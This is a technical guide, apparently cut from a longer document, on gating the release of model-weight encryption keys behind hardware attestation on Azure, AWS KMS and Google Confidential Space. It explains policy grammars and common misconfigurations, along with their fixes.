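If the microcode version were 45, rule 1 would not add the `patched` claim, so rule 2 would not match and the machine would get no token. The same would happen to the good machine if the owner swapped the first two rules, because `patched` wouldn't exist yet when the engine reached the `permit()` rule. In Rego, by contrast, the order of rules has no effect.

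Microsoft says the AMD report on Azure's confidential machines contains measurements of the virtual firmware. As with `tdx_mrtd`, this policy therefore doesn't identify the owner's operating system. *Claim sets* also lists no claims about GPUs, so the owner has to check NVIDIA's evidence elsewhere.

### Version 1.2 and the boot log

A TPM can supply evidence about the software that starts after the firmware. During a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one, adds the hash to a PCR and writes an entry in a log. Version 1.2 of the policy language lets policy authors search this log.

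| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sections besides the version number | authorization and issuance rules | the same, plus configuration rules |
| Source of claims such as `secureBootEnabled` | the service supplies them | the author can compute them from the log |
| Functions | none | `JmesPath`, `JsonToClaimValue`, `ContainsOnlyValue` and others |

The functions first appeared in version 1.2, so policies in version 1.1 can't search the log either. Microsoft's *How to author an attestation policy* still states that the service supports only version 1.0, but the samples for version 1.2 contradict this.

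JMESPath is a query language for JSON. The service supplies the log as a claim called `events`, and the author extracts values from it. These rules for secure boot follow Microsoft's, with different names and simpler queries:

```
e:[type=="events", issuer=="AttestationService"]
    => add(type="bootSettings", value=JmesPath(e.value,
       "Events[?EventTypeString == 'EV_EFI_VARIABLE_DRIVER_CONFIG']"));

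s:[type=="bootSettings", issuer=="AttestationPolicy"]
    => issue(type="secureBootEnabled", value=JsonToClaimValue(JmesPath(s.value,
       "[?ProcessedData.UnicodeName == 'SecureBoot'].ProcessedData.VariableData
        | length(@) == `1` && @[0] == 'AQ'")));

![type=="secureBootEnabled", issuer=="AttestationPolicy"]
    => issue(type="secureBootEnabled", value=false);
```

The first rule selects the log entries about firmware settings. The second checks whether exactly one of them has the name "SecureBoot" and the value "AQ", which encodes the number 1. `JsonToClaimValue` converts the result to a claim value. The exclamation mark in the third rule means that no claim matches the condition, so this rule supplies `false` if the second rule produced nothing.

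In the queries, numbers go in backticks and strings in single quotation marks. One of Microsoft's samples has `PcrIndex == '20'`, while a similar sample has the 20 in backticks. The register index is a number, so the version with quotation marks never matches the entry.

A policy can also check the registers directly instead of using the log. Another sample reads the `pcrs` claim and permits the request only if PCRs 0 to 3 all match known hashes. By convention, these registers cover the firmware and its settings, so to approve a particular image, the owner would have to add the registers for the boot loader and the kernel.

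For Linux machines, version 1.2 can also read entries from the kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture, which continues to measure files after boot. Microsoft's *신뢰할 수 있는 플랫폼 모듈 증명*, a Korean page on TPM attestation, includes a policy that extracts the kernel version and the kernel's built-in trusted keys from these entries.

Configuration rules control the engine itself. Microsoft lists two, both for TPM and VBS evidence:

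- `require_valid_aik_cert` determines whether the key that signs the TPM's evidence needs a valid certificate. The default is true.
- `required_pcr_mask` determines which registers the signed evidence must include. Each bit stands for one register, and the default, `0xFFFFFF`, requires PCRs 0 to 23.

Requiring fewer PCRs in the mask can weaken rules elsewhere in the policy. Many of the sample queries read log entries for PCRs 12, 13, 19 and 20. If the owner requires only PCRs 0 to 7, a client can leave out the registers needed to verify those entries.

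Microsoft describes the grammar as broadly the same for all types of evidence, but its version 1.2 samples are for TPM and VBS. Microsoft's list of claims for `SevSnpVm` includes neither `events` nor `pcrs`, so the owner of the weights can't assume that these queries work for that type. A confidential virtual machine on Azure can instead request guest attestation, which covers its virtual TPM. The sample guest attestation token reports secure boot, debugging and the operating system's version. It also lists which registers the machine attested, but not their values, so a key server can't identify the exact image from the token.

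### Can a client's own claim satisfy a rule?

A condition holds if at least one claim fits it, and the client may add claims of its own. Suppose an attacker starts the machine in debug mode, and its client adds a claim with the same type as the service's:

| Type | Value | Issuer |
|---|---|---|
| `x-ms-sevsnpvm-is-debuggable` | true | `AttestationService` |
| `x-ms-sevsnpvm-is-debuggable` | false | `CustomClaim` |

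The condition `[type=="x-ms-sevsnpvm-is-debuggable", value==false]` is true because the second claim matches it. If the condition also requires `issuer=="AttestationService"`, as in the owner's policy above, neither claim matches and the machine fails.

Microsoft's documentation explains that a claim has to satisfy only the tests present in a condition, so a condition without an issuer test accepts any issuer. The same page states that the issuer defaults to `CustomClaim` if nobody defines it. This default must apply to claims, not conditions. Otherwise, a condition without an issuer test would match only the client's claims, and Microsoft's own SGX samples would reject every honest enclave.

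The documentation also includes an example in which the client and the service each supply a claim called `OSName`, and the rule compares them. Microsoft doesn't warn that a client could imitate a service claim by giving its own claim the same name. The samples in *How to author an attestation policy* test the issuer in every condition, but the SGX policies in *Claim sets* never do.

Whether the attack works in practice depends on which names the service accepts from a client. In guest attestation, the client can send any key-value pairs as metadata, and the service returns them in the token. Microsoft mentions no reserved names, but it doesn't say that the policy engine reads these pairs as separate claims. For SGX, the service puts the client's runtime data inside the `x-ms-runtime` claim, which would keep names in that data from colliding with the service's own.

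Reserved names would give little protection to claims that the policy's author invents. In the sample that compares four registers, the last rule begins like this:

```
[type=="pcr0Validated", value==true] &&
```

The name `pcr0Validated` exists only in that policy, so the service probably does not reserve it. If the client can add four claims with the right names and the value true, the rule permits a machine whose registers match none of the expected values. Adding `issuer=="AttestationPolicy"` to each condition prevents this.

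Another of Microsoft's samples combines this weakness with a missing rule. It issues `PlatformAttested` only if secure boot is on and an antimalware driver loaded early in the boot. The driver rule reads a claim called `boolProperties`, which no rule in the sample creates, so the policy always records the driver as absent, and a client that adds no claims of its own can never get `PlatformAttested`. A client that can add its own claim for the driver could get it, because the final rule doesn't test the issuer. As printed, the sample also lacks `type=` in its last action, which an author would have to correct before using it.

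The owner can check for the problem by attesting a machine in debug mode whose client sends a false `is-debuggable` claim. If the service issues a token, the policy needs issuer tests. These tests have no downside, so they are worth including even if the service doesn't issue a token.

### When evidence is missing

Rules that begin with an exclamation mark supply a value when the earlier rules have produced none. Microsoft's samples don't all supply the cautious value:

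| Claim | Value if no earlier rule produced one | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `secureBootEnabled` | false | unfavourable |
| `codeIntegrityEnabled` (Windows checks drivers and system files as it loads them) | false | unfavourable |
| `bootDebuggingDisabled` | false | unfavourable |
| `testSigningDisabled` | false | unfavourable |
| `notSafeMode` | **true** | favourable |
| `notWinPE` (not the minimal Windows used for installation) | **true** | favourable |
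| `MaliciousDriverLoaded` | **false** | favourable |

With these rules, a machine whose log contains none of the relevant entries gets a token that reports both code integrity and safe mode as off. A key server that requires both `codeIntegrityEnabled` and `notSafeMode` rejects the token, but one that relies on `notSafeMode` alone accepts it. The token doesn't show whether a value came from the log or from a default.

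Microsoft gives no reason for the difference. One plausible explanation is that Windows logs an entry for safe mode only when safe mode is on, so a healthy machine would normally have no such entry. Code integrity would differ because a healthy machine records that code integrity is on. In both cases, the grammar lets the policy author write any value after `value=`.

A favourable default can also hide a mistake in the policy. The rules for safe mode and code integrity both depend on the `boolProperties` claim, and two of Microsoft's samples omit the line that creates it. If an author copies the rules without that line, `codeIntegrityEnabled` is false for every machine, which somebody soon notices. But `notSafeMode` is also true for every machine, including one in safe mode, and that error is as easy to miss as a misspelled claim in a Rego `deny` rule.

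Some sample rules overlook a value that is present. A query for the antimalware driver stores its answer in `elamDriverLoaded`, but the next rule is:

```
[type=="elamDriverLoaded", issuer=="AttestationPolicy"]
    => issue(type="ELAMDriverLoaded", value=true);
```

The condition doesn't test the value, so the token reports the driver as loaded even if the value was false. The sample rule for BitLocker, which is Windows disk encryption, has the same fault. So does the first policy in *How to author an attestation policy*, which permits any machine that has a `secureBootEnabled` claim, whether the claim's value is true or false. The later examples on that page add `value==true`.

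An owner who wants missing evidence to count against a machine can change the favourable defaults. But if Windows omits the safe mode entry during a normal boot, defaulting `notSafeMode` to false would reject every healthy machine. Before changing that default, the owner should attest the same machine once in normal mode and once in safe mode, using a policy that issues the whole `events` claim, and compare the two logs.

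## How does Azure Secure Key Release check a token before exporting a key?

The key to the weights is stored in Azure Key Vault, a separate service, rather than in the Azure Attestation token. Key Vault's Secure Key Release feature exports a key to a machine whose token satisfies the key's release policy. It works in Key Vault's Premium tier and in a related service, Managed HSM. Both keep such keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that keys normally never leave.

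Software normally encrypts large files such as model weights with a symmetric key, but an ordinary vault holds only RSA and elliptic-curve keys, according to Microsoft's reference page on keys. The owner can encrypt the symmetric key with an RSA key from the vault and store the encrypted key beside the weights. A machine that receives the RSA private key can then decrypt the symmetric key and use it to decrypt the weights. Managed HSM can also hold symmetric keys.

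### From exportable key to wrapped key

1. **Create the key.** The owner creates an HSM-backed key, marks it exportable and attaches a release policy. According to Microsoft's *az keyvault key*, a command-line reference, the person creating it needs the `export` permission.
2. **Grant access.** The owner gives the virtual machine a managed identity, which is an account that Azure runs on the machine's behalf, and grants this identity the `release` permission.
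3. **Attest.** Software in the guest sends its evidence to an Azure Attestation instance and receives a token.
4. **Request the key.** The guest sends Key Vault two tokens. An access token in the request header proves the machine's identity, and the body contains the attestation token.
5. **Check the issuer.** Key Vault compares the attestation token's `iss` claim, which names the issuer, with the `authority` field in the release policy. The issuer has to publish its signing keys in a standard format so that Key Vault can check the signature.
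6. **Check the claims.** Key Vault evaluates the policy's conditions against the token.
7. **Wrap the key.** Key Vault looks in `x-ms-runtime.keys`, a list of public keys in the token, and takes the first RSA key marked for encryption. It encrypts the exported key with a temporary AES key, encrypts the AES key with this RSA key and returns the result in a signed response.
8. **Unwrap it.** The guest decrypts the result with the matching private key, which is sealed to its virtual TPM.

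In Microsoft's walkthrough for confidential virtual machines, the public key in step 7 is named `TpmEphemeralEncryptionKey`. Inside `x-ms-isolation-tee`, the sample token also has a key marked for encryption, but Key Vault ignores that key.

Azure exports the key only if the requesting identity has the `release` permission and the request includes an attestation token showing that the machine is compliant.

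The release policy controls only the release operation. An account with the `decrypt` or `unwrapKey` permission can have Key Vault decrypt the weights' symmetric key inside the HSM and return it in plaintext, without attestation. The owner should grant the machine's identity only `release`, as Microsoft's walkthrough does, and check who else can use the key. The owner can also disable both decryption operations in the key's settings.

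An expiry date on the key doesn't stop its release either. Microsoft exempts the `release` and `decrypt` operations from the key's validity dates so that customers can still recover old data. If the owner rents a machine until June and sets the key to expire then, the machine can still obtain the key in July. To prevent this, the owner has to disable the key or withdraw the permission.

The attestation token lasts eight hours. Microsoft's sample script doesn't supply a nonce, and a release policy can compare claims only with fixed values, so it can't require a new nonce for each request. A guest can therefore reuse a token until it expires.

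### The policy grammar

Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* defines a release policy as a JSON document with a version number and a list called `anyOf`. Each entry names one authority and contains either `allOf`, which requires every condition to hold, or `anyOf`, which requires at least one. Key Vault releases the key if any entry succeeds.

A condition consists of a claim name, an operator and a value:

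| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `equals`, `notEquals` | the claim has, or doesn't have, this value |
| `less`, `lessOrEquals` | the claim is below, or at most, this value |
| `greater`, `greaterOrEquals` | the claim is above, or at least, this value |
| `exists` | the claim is present |

The value can be a string, a number, true or false, but not an object. Dots in a claim name access fields in nested objects, as in `x-ms-isolation-tee.x-ms-compliance-status`. The grammar cannot address individual array elements.

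A condition fails if the claim it tests is missing. A condition that debug mode `notEquals` true therefore fails for a machine without the debug claim. The `!=` operator in Rego behaves the same way. This rule makes the meaning of `"exists": false` unclear. A policy author would expect that condition to hold when the claim is absent, but under the rule it could never hold.

Which operators work is also uncertain. The grammar lists all seven, but according to the text below it, the "first iteration" allows only `equals`, and the walkthrough for confidential virtual machines gives the same restriction. Yet Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* uses `greater` to set a minimum version for an SGX enclave.

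The owner can test a policy operator such as `greaterOrEquals` with two throwaway keys. The sample machine in the walkthrough reports microcode version 115, so one key could require at least version 50 and the other at least version 200. If the operator works, the machine receives only the first key.

Policy authors should check the logic of Microsoft's examples before copying them. Microsoft describes one SGX example as accepting either the enclave's signer or its measurement, but the policy uses `allOf`, which requires both. Another example puts its authorities in an outer `allOf`, although the grammar permits only `anyOf` there.

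### Can conditions be nested?

The grammar page states that authors may nest `anyOf` and `allOf` inside each other and gives two examples. But a comment in the sample policy in Microsoft's tutorial *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* states that authors can't nest or combine them "yet".

Both pages rule out using `anyOf` and `allOf` side by side in the same authority entry, which may be what the tutorial means by "combine". They contradict each other on nesting, which the grammar page still permitted in August 2026. The grammar is the better guide, because the tutorial refers readers to it for the syntax, and the word "yet" suggests that the tutorial's comment describes an early version.

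The owner doesn't need to rely on either page, because a flat policy can express the same rule. Suppose the policy should require secure boot and accept either of two machines. Instead of nesting the choice of machine, the owner can list the same authority twice:

```json
{
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "anyOf": [
    {"authority": "verifier.example", "allOf": [
      {"claim": "secureboot", "equals": true},
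      {"claim": "x-ms-azurevm-vmid", "equals": "AAA"}
    ]},
    {"authority": "verifier.example", "allOf": [
      {"claim": "secureboot", "equals": true},
      {"claim": "x-ms-azurevm-vmid", "equals": "BBB"}
    ]}
  ]
}
```

Both pages allow this form. It works for any combination of AND and OR, but the policy grows quickly. For example, a policy that accepts three machines and two firmware measurements needs six entries.

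### A policy for an AMD SEV-SNP machine

Microsoft's walkthrough uses a policy with two conditions, the type of TEE and the compliance status. For the weights, the owner might add three more. In this version, the authority lacks its "https" prefix and the machine's ID is shortened:

```json
{
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "anyOf": [{
    "authority": "sharedweu.weu.attest.azure.net",
    "allOf": [
      {"claim": "secureboot", "equals": true},
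      {"claim": "x-ms-isolation-tee.x-ms-attestation-type",
       "equals": "sevsnpvm"},
      {"claim": "x-ms-azurevm-vmid", "equals": "6506B531"},
      {"claim": "x-ms-isolation-tee.x-ms-sevsnpvm-is-debuggable",
       "equals": false},
      {"claim": "x-ms-isolation-tee.x-ms-compliance-status",
       "equals": "azure-compliant-cvm"}
    ]
  }]
}
```

The sample token in the walkthrough comes from this authority and meets all five conditions, so Key Vault would release the key. If the host had started the machine in debug mode, the debug condition would fail, and so would `allOf`.

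The claim paths depend on how the machine attested. Guest attestation, which the walkthrough uses, covers the virtual TPM as well as the AMD report. A machine can also have only its AMD report attested, and Microsoft's *Examples of an attestation token* shows that this token has a different layout:

| | Guest attestation | AMD report only |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level `x-ms-attestation-type` | "azurevm" | "sevsnpvm" |
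| Position of `x-ms-compliance-status` | inside `x-ms-isolation-tee` | top level |

Microsoft's example policies include both layouts without explaining the difference. If a policy uses the wrong paths, the key isn't released, because the type doesn't match and the compliance status is missing.

### What "compliant" leaves open

The value "azure-compliant-cvm" means Azure Attestation recognises the machine as a compliant Azure confidential virtual machine. Microsoft doesn't define the status further in its list of claims, but the design of guest attestation shows which evidence covers which software.

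According to Microsoft's design document, the AMD report covers the virtual firmware and the "paravisor", a layer of Microsoft software that runs inside the TEE and contains the virtual TPM. The report also authenticates the key that the TPM uses to sign the PCRs. Only these registers cover the customer's operating system, and the token omits their values.

Each condition in the policy therefore establishes something limited:

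| Condition | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Type is "sevsnpvm" | the processor is a genuine AMD chip with SEV-SNP | which machine this is |
| Status is "azure-compliant-cvm" | the machine is a confidential virtual machine of a kind that Azure accepts | the customer's operating system and programs |
| Debug mode is off | the host can't read memory through SEV-SNP's debug mode | debugging tools inside the guest |
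| Secure boot is on | the firmware checked the signatures of the boot software | which signed system started, and what ran later |
| Machine ID matches | this is the machine the owner named | what an administrator has installed on it |

Another customer's confidential machine can satisfy the walkthrough's two conditions, so only the access permission keeps that machine from getting the key. An Azure administrator might grant the permission to the wrong identity, and checking the machine ID protects against this mistake.

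None of the five conditions stops someone with administrator rights on the right machine from installing a program that copies out the weights. That program can request an attestation token and an access token just as the approved software does. The claims that the policy checks have the same values for both programs, so Key Vault releases the key.

On Azure Container Instances, which runs containers without the customer managing a virtual machine, the release policy can identify the customer's software. Microsoft explains that at launch the host puts the hash of a security policy describing the approved containers into the AMD report's `HOSTDATA` field. The release policy can then compare the token's `x-ms-sevsnpvm-hostdata` claim with the expected hash. In the walkthrough's token for an ordinary confidential virtual machine, this claim contains only zeros. An owner who wants to approve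 a particular operating system image on such a machine needs a verifier that compares the PCR values themselves, such as Trustee.

Azure's token has no GPU claims, so the guest would have to check NVIDIA's evidence itself before using the key. The release policy can't confirm that the guest contains the program that does this check.

### The authority behind the claims

Azure divides the decision between two policies:

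| | Attestation policy | Release policy |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | one type of evidence at one Azure Attestation instance | one key |
| Input | claims from the evidence | claims in the finished token |
| If the machine fails | it gets no token | it gets no key, but keeps its token |
| Language | Azure Attestation's rule language | the JSON grammar above |

The attestation policy can also make checks that the release policy may not support. If `greaterOrEquals` does not work in Key Vault, the attestation policy could check the microcode version and issue a claim called `patched`, which the release policy would test with `equals`. The owner should first confirm that the new claim appears in the token, because guest attestation tokens have the type "azurevm", which is not among the four policy types in Microsoft's command-line tool.

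Relying on such a claim means trusting whoever controls the attestation policy. In one of Microsoft's sample policies, a machine gets a token only if secure boot is on, and the token then contains `SecurityLevelValue` with the value 100. Suppose a hosting company runs an instance with this policy, and the owner's release policy names the instance and requires the value 100. Someone at the company could replace the attestation policy with this one:

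```
version=1.0;
authorizationrules { => permit(); };
issuancerules { => issue(type="SecurityLevelValue", value=100); };
```

A machine with secure boot off now gets a token with the same claim. The issuer and the signature are still correct, so Key Vault releases the key even though nobody has changed the release policy.

Changing the attestation policy requires the Attestation Contributor role on the instance. According to Microsoft's security guidance, people with the Owner or Contributor role on the subscription or resource group that contains the instance inherit this permission. If the hosting company manages the subscription, its administrators probably have it.

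The owner can avoid this by creating an instance in a subscription that only the owner controls. The owner can also use one of Microsoft's regional shared instances, which *Microsoft Azure Attestation is now generally available* (Dittakavi, 2021) recommends for customers who don't need custom policies. No customer can change a shared instance's policy, but that policy contains none of the owner's rules, so the release policy has to include every condition.

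With any instance, a release policy is safer if it tests hardware claims, such as the debug flag, than if it relies only on a summary like `SecurityLevelValue`. This assumes that a custom attestation policy can't issue its own claim under the hardware claim's name, and Microsoft's documentation doesn't confirm this. The release policy can also require a particular value of `x-ms-policy-hash`, the token's hash of the attestation policy.

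Each additional authority is another way to get the key, because a token has to satisfy only one entry. An owner who lists five instances has to trust all five administrators to be careful. Adding instances in case a region fails may be unnecessary, since Microsoft redirects requests to a paired region at the same address.

Microsoft's documentation is also inconsistent about whether the authority can be a verifier other than Azure Attestation. The tutorial says it can't. The grammar page says other services may work if they publish their signing keys through OpenID Connect, a standard login protocol, and use a certificate that traces back to the certificate company DigiCert. Their tokens would also have to put the guest's public key in `x-ms-runtime.keys`. An owner who wants a verifier independent of Microsoft should test this with a throwaway key before relying on it. Even if it works,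 Microsoft's Key Vault still evaluates the release policy and exports the key.

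## How do AWS KMS and Google Cloud make attestation a condition of access?

Azure divides the decision between a verifier and a key vault. AWS Key Management Service (KMS) both checks the signed evidence and applies the owner's rule, which is a condition in the key's ordinary access policy. Google Cloud has a separate verifier, and an identity service tests the claims in the verifier's token before the machine can use the key.

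### What AWS KMS checks

Nitro Enclaves and whole virtual machines can both attest to AWS KMS. A Nitro Enclave is an isolated environment that takes processor cores and memory from a rented virtual machine, its "parent instance", and can communicate only with that parent. Whole virtual machines attest through a virtual TPM called NitroTPM, an option AWS (2025) announced in September 2025. An enclave has no GPU, so a model that needs GPUs would have to run on an attested virtual machine. In both cases AWS's hypervisor signs the evidence, which AWS calls an attestation document.

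The main keys in KMS never leave the service. The owner therefore encrypts the weights with a separate data key, has KMS encrypt the data key, and stores the result beside the weights. The machine recovers the data key as follows:

1. Software in the machine creates a key pair and obtains an attestation document that contains the public half.
2. It sends KMS a `Decrypt` request with the encrypted data key and the document. It also needs ordinary AWS credentials.
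3. KMS checks the document's signature and rejects it if it is more than five minutes old.
4. KMS compares the measurements in the document with the conditions in the key's policy.
5. If they match, KMS decrypts the data key and encrypts it to the public key from the document.

AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* lists five operations that can depend on attestation: `Decrypt`, `DeriveSharedSecret`, `GenerateDataKey`, `GenerateDataKeyPair` and `GenerateRandom`. `Encrypt` and `ReEncrypt` requests can't include an attestation document.

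The attestation document isn't tied to the rest of the KMS request. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026), an analysis by a security consultancy, explains that a malicious parent instance can copy the document and reuse it for five minutes with other operations or other encrypted keys. The parent can't read KMS's responses, but it can pass them to the enclave and perhaps confuse the program there. A nonce doesn't prevent this because KMS ignores it. Trail of Bits recommends that the enclave open its own encrypted connection to KMS, which keeps the parent from seeing or changing the traffic.

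### What the condition keys measure

AWS calls the name of a testable value a "condition key", although it isn't a cryptographic key. All of these names begin with `kms:RecipientAttestation:`.

| Machine | End of the name | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave | `ImageSha384` or `PCR0` | the whole enclave image |
| Enclave | `PCR1` | the kernel and boot files |
| Enclave | `PCR2` | the application |
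| Enclave | `PCR3` | the access role assigned to the parent instance |
| Enclave | `PCR4` | the parent instance's ID |
| Enclave | `PCR8` | the certificate that signed the image |
| Virtual machine | `NitroTPMPCR4` | the boot program |
| Virtual machine | `NitroTPMPCR7` | the Secure Boot policy |
| Virtual machine | `NitroTPMPCR12` | the command line passed to the boot program |

`PCR0` identifies the software in an enclave, but not on a virtual machine. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* states that PCR0 and PCR1 are constants on a virtual machine, so that AWS can update its early boot code. A condition on `NitroTPMPCR0` would therefore not distinguish one image from another.

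For enclaves, AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* recommends testing PCR3 and PCR8 together, because the policy stays valid when the owner publishes a new signed image. As with signed containers in Trustee, such a policy also accepts an old signed image with a known flaw. A policy that tests PCR0 accepts only one image, so the owner has to update it with every release.

For virtual machines, AWS supports special disk images whose boot program contains the hashes of everything it may load. PCR4 can then cover the whole image, but only if nobody changes the command line. An advisory reproduced by Mondoo, a security company, describes how an account operator could turn off the file system's integrity check by changing the command line, without changing PCR4. The owner therefore has to test PCR12 as well, or use Secure Boot and test PCR7. These values describe the machine as it started. AWS's *Attestable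 AMIs* explains that a change made after launch alters them only if it persists and the machine restarts.

### A key policy statement, line by line

Suppose the owner has approved two images, with the hashes shortened here, and runs them on attested virtual machines. The key policy could contain this statement:

```json
{
  "Sid": "ReleaseWeightsKey",
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/model-server"},
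  "Action": "kms:Decrypt",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEqualsIgnoreCase": {
      "kms:RecipientAttestation:NitroTPMPCR4": ["ab12f0", "cd34e9"],
      "kms:RecipientAttestation:NitroTPMPCR12": "000000"
    }
  }
}
```

| Part | Effect |
|---|---|
| `Sid` | a label, with no effect on the decision |
| `Effect` | the statement grants access |
| `Principal` | the request must come from the role `model-server` |
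| `Action` | the statement covers only decryption |
| `Resource` | in a key policy, `*` means this key |
| `StringEqualsIgnoreCase` | the values must match exactly, apart from upper and lower case |
| `NitroTPMPCR4` | either approved image is acceptable |
| `NitroTPMPCR12` | the command line must also be unmodified |

AWS combines multiple values for one condition key with OR, and separate condition keys in the same block with AND. If the request has no attestation document, the condition fails and the statement grants nothing. Operators that end in `IfExists` instead treat a missing value as a match, so with `StringEqualsIgnoreCaseIfExists`, the same statement would let the role decrypt the data key without any attestation.

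The role matters even when the measurements are right. Containment Chamber's *AWS KMS Policy for TEE Auto-Unseal*, the documentation of a small software project, describes two clusters that run the same image under the same role. Each can decrypt the other's secrets because nothing in the policy distinguishes them. Giving each cluster its own role fixes this. The policy statement also doesn't test the GPU, because AWS has no condition key for GPU evidence. As on Azure, the approved image has to check the GPU before it uses the key. On AWS, the policy at least identifies the image that contains this check.

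### How another grant makes attestation optional

KMS accepts a request if at least one rule allows it and no rule denies it. The rules can be in the key policy, in the account's identity and access management (IAM) policies, or in separate permissions called grants. The statement above therefore adds one way to get the key without removing any others.

Trail of Bits gives an example of a key policy with two statements. The first is AWS's default, which has no condition and lets a principal whose name ends in `:root` perform every KMS operation (`kms:*`). The second requires the right PCR0.

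This statement covers the whole account, not just its root user, and lets IAM policies grant access to the key. Any role with `kms:Decrypt` in its IAM policy can then decrypt the data key from an ordinary laptop. AWS adds this statement if a customer creates a key without a policy.

Ruiz and Vílchez López, in *Your LLM Runs in a Nitro Enclave. Who’s Checking the Enclave?*, describe the same fault in policies that protect model weights, where someone adds the attestation condition but forgets to remove an older statement for administrators. They also write that a role with permission for every KMS operation can't bypass a statement that requires attestation. That is true of that one statement, but the role can get access through the default statement if it is still there.

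The owner can narrow the default statement. Trail of Bits suggests replacing `:root` with one administrator role that can manage the key but not decrypt with it. AWS suggests changing `kms:*` to "everything except `kms:Decrypt`". That still allows `ReEncrypt`, which makes KMS decrypt data and encrypt it again under a second key. Someone with permission to use it could re-encrypt the data key under a KMS key of their own and then decrypt it.

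### How to write an explicit deny

A deny overrides every allow, including those in IAM policies and grants. It is useful when the owner can't be sure of finding every permission, for example because several administrators write IAM policies in the account. Prowler, a security scanning tool that can also search for the fault automatically, recommends one that applies whenever attestation is absent. For the weights, it could look like this:

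```json
{
  "Sid": "DenyOtherImages",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Principal": "*",
  "Action": ["kms:Decrypt", "kms:ReEncryptFrom"],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEqualsIgnoreCase": {
      "kms:RecipientAttestation:NitroTPMPCR4": ["ab12f0", "cd34e9"]
    }
  }
}
```

The statement denies a request without an attestation document because AWS treats a negated comparison as true when the value is absent, according to its *IAM JSON policy elements*. In Rego, `!=` with a missing claim is undefined, so a `deny` rule built on it wouldn't fire. If the owner lists several images, the AWS statement denies a request only when the measurement matches none of them.

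`kms:ReEncryptFrom` is the permission to re-encrypt this key's data under another key. `ReEncrypt` never carries an attestation document, so the statement always blocks it. The statement would also block `Encrypt`, which the owner needs to encrypt the data key, so the owner should leave `kms:Encrypt` out of the list and withdraw that permission after the initial setup. Someone who can call `Encrypt` can't read the weights, but Trail of Bits shows that they could replace the stored data key and ciphertext with their own, making the machine load a different model.

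The owner also has to write a separate deny for PCR12. All the conditions in one block must be true before a deny takes effect, so a single statement with both registers stops only requests in which both are wrong:

| Request | One deny that tests both registers | Two denies, one for each register |
|---|---|---|
| Both registers match | not denied | not denied |
| Right image, altered command line | **not denied** | denied |
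| Wrong image, unmodified command line | **not denied** | denied |
| Neither register matches | denied | denied |
| No attestation document | denied | denied |

A request that isn't denied still needs permission. In the middle two rows, a leftover default statement and an IAM policy could supply it.

These deny statements would also block every enclave, because an enclave's attestation document has no NitroTPM values, so the owner should use another KMS key for enclaves. Anyone with permission to edit the key policy can also remove the statements.

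### Zeros in place of a measurement

An enclave that starts in debug mode produces attestation documents with zeros in place of the hashes of its code. Debug mode also exposes the enclave to the parent instance, so it can't keep the weights secret. AWS's documentation states that these attestation documents "can't be used for cryptographic attestation", which a reader could take to mean that KMS rejects them.

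A tutorial from a company that sells confidential computing software depends on KMS accepting them. Anjuna's *Updating the KMS policy to authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves* has readers write a policy that requires PCR0 to be 96 zeros, and then check that a debug enclave can decrypt a secret. The tutorial warns that debug enclaves should never get production secrets, but a developer who forgets to replace the zeros leaves the key open. All debug enclaves report the same zeros, whatever program they run:

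| PCR0 values in the policy | Approved image, normal mode | Approved image, debug mode | Attacker's program, debug mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved hash | release | refuse | refuse |
| Zeros | refuse | **release** | **release** |
| Approved hash and zeros | release | **release** | **release** |

The last row is the hardest to notice because the production system works. The requester still needs the right role, but the company that operates the machine for the owner may well have it. PCR3 and PCR4 keep their real values in debug mode, according to Anjuna, so testing them restricts where the enclave runs but not which code it runs.

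The sources are less clear about whether PCR8 is zeroed in debug mode. AWS says that all the values are zeros, and Anjuna says that all except PCR3 and PCR4 are, but Ruiz and Vílchez López list only PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2. If PCR8 still identified the signer, a policy based on AWS's recommended pair, PCR3 and PCR8, would accept a signed image in debug mode. The owner can test this with a signed debug enclave and a throwaway secret, or add a condition on PCR0.

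On an attested virtual machine, PCR12 should contain zeros, which mean that nobody added anything to the command line. A search for zeros left in policies by mistake, or for zeros in the PCR values that AWS CloudTrail logs, therefore has to distinguish `PCR0` from `NitroTPMPCR12`.

### How Google Cloud turns a token into access

Google's equivalent is Confidential Space, a hardened operating system image that runs a single container in a confidential virtual machine. Google's *Securing ML models and Intellectual Property using Confidential Space* is a tutorial about a company that wants another company to run its model without being able to copy it. Applied to an encrypted model, the process has these steps:

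1. A launcher in the virtual machine downloads the container and records its hash and configuration in the machine's virtual TPM.
2. Google Cloud Attestation, the verifier, checks the TPM's signed registers and the boot log and issues a token. The launcher fetches a new one every hour.
3. The container presents the token to a *workload identity pool*, a service that exchanges outside credentials for ones that Google Cloud accepts. The owner controls this pool.
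4. The pool tests the token against the owner's *attribute condition*.
5. If the condition is true, the container gets an access token for an account that may use the decryption key.

In the tutorial, the account reads the model directly from storage instead of using a key.

The attribute condition is a single expression in Common Expression Language (CEL), which Google designed for short tests. CEL uses `&&` as Azure's language does and `in` as Rego does, and `||` means OR. The name `assertion` stands for the token. With the hash and the account name shortened, a condition for the weights might be:

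```
assertion.swname == "CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE" &&
"STABLE" in assertion.submods.confidential_space.support_attributes &&
assertion.hwmodel == "GCP_INTEL_TDX" &&
assertion.submods.container.image_digest == "sha256:837ccb" &&
"runner@host.example" in assertion.google_service_accounts &&
assertion.submods.nvidia_gpu.cc_mode == "ON"
```

**The operating system.** The second line is needed to exclude debug versions of Confidential Space, which have the same `swname` but no support attributes. `STABLE` means Google still supports the image. Google can withdraw the attribute if it discovers a serious flaw, and from April 2027 an image will lose it after about six months. A machine that has run longer than that will then fail the condition the next time it needs access.

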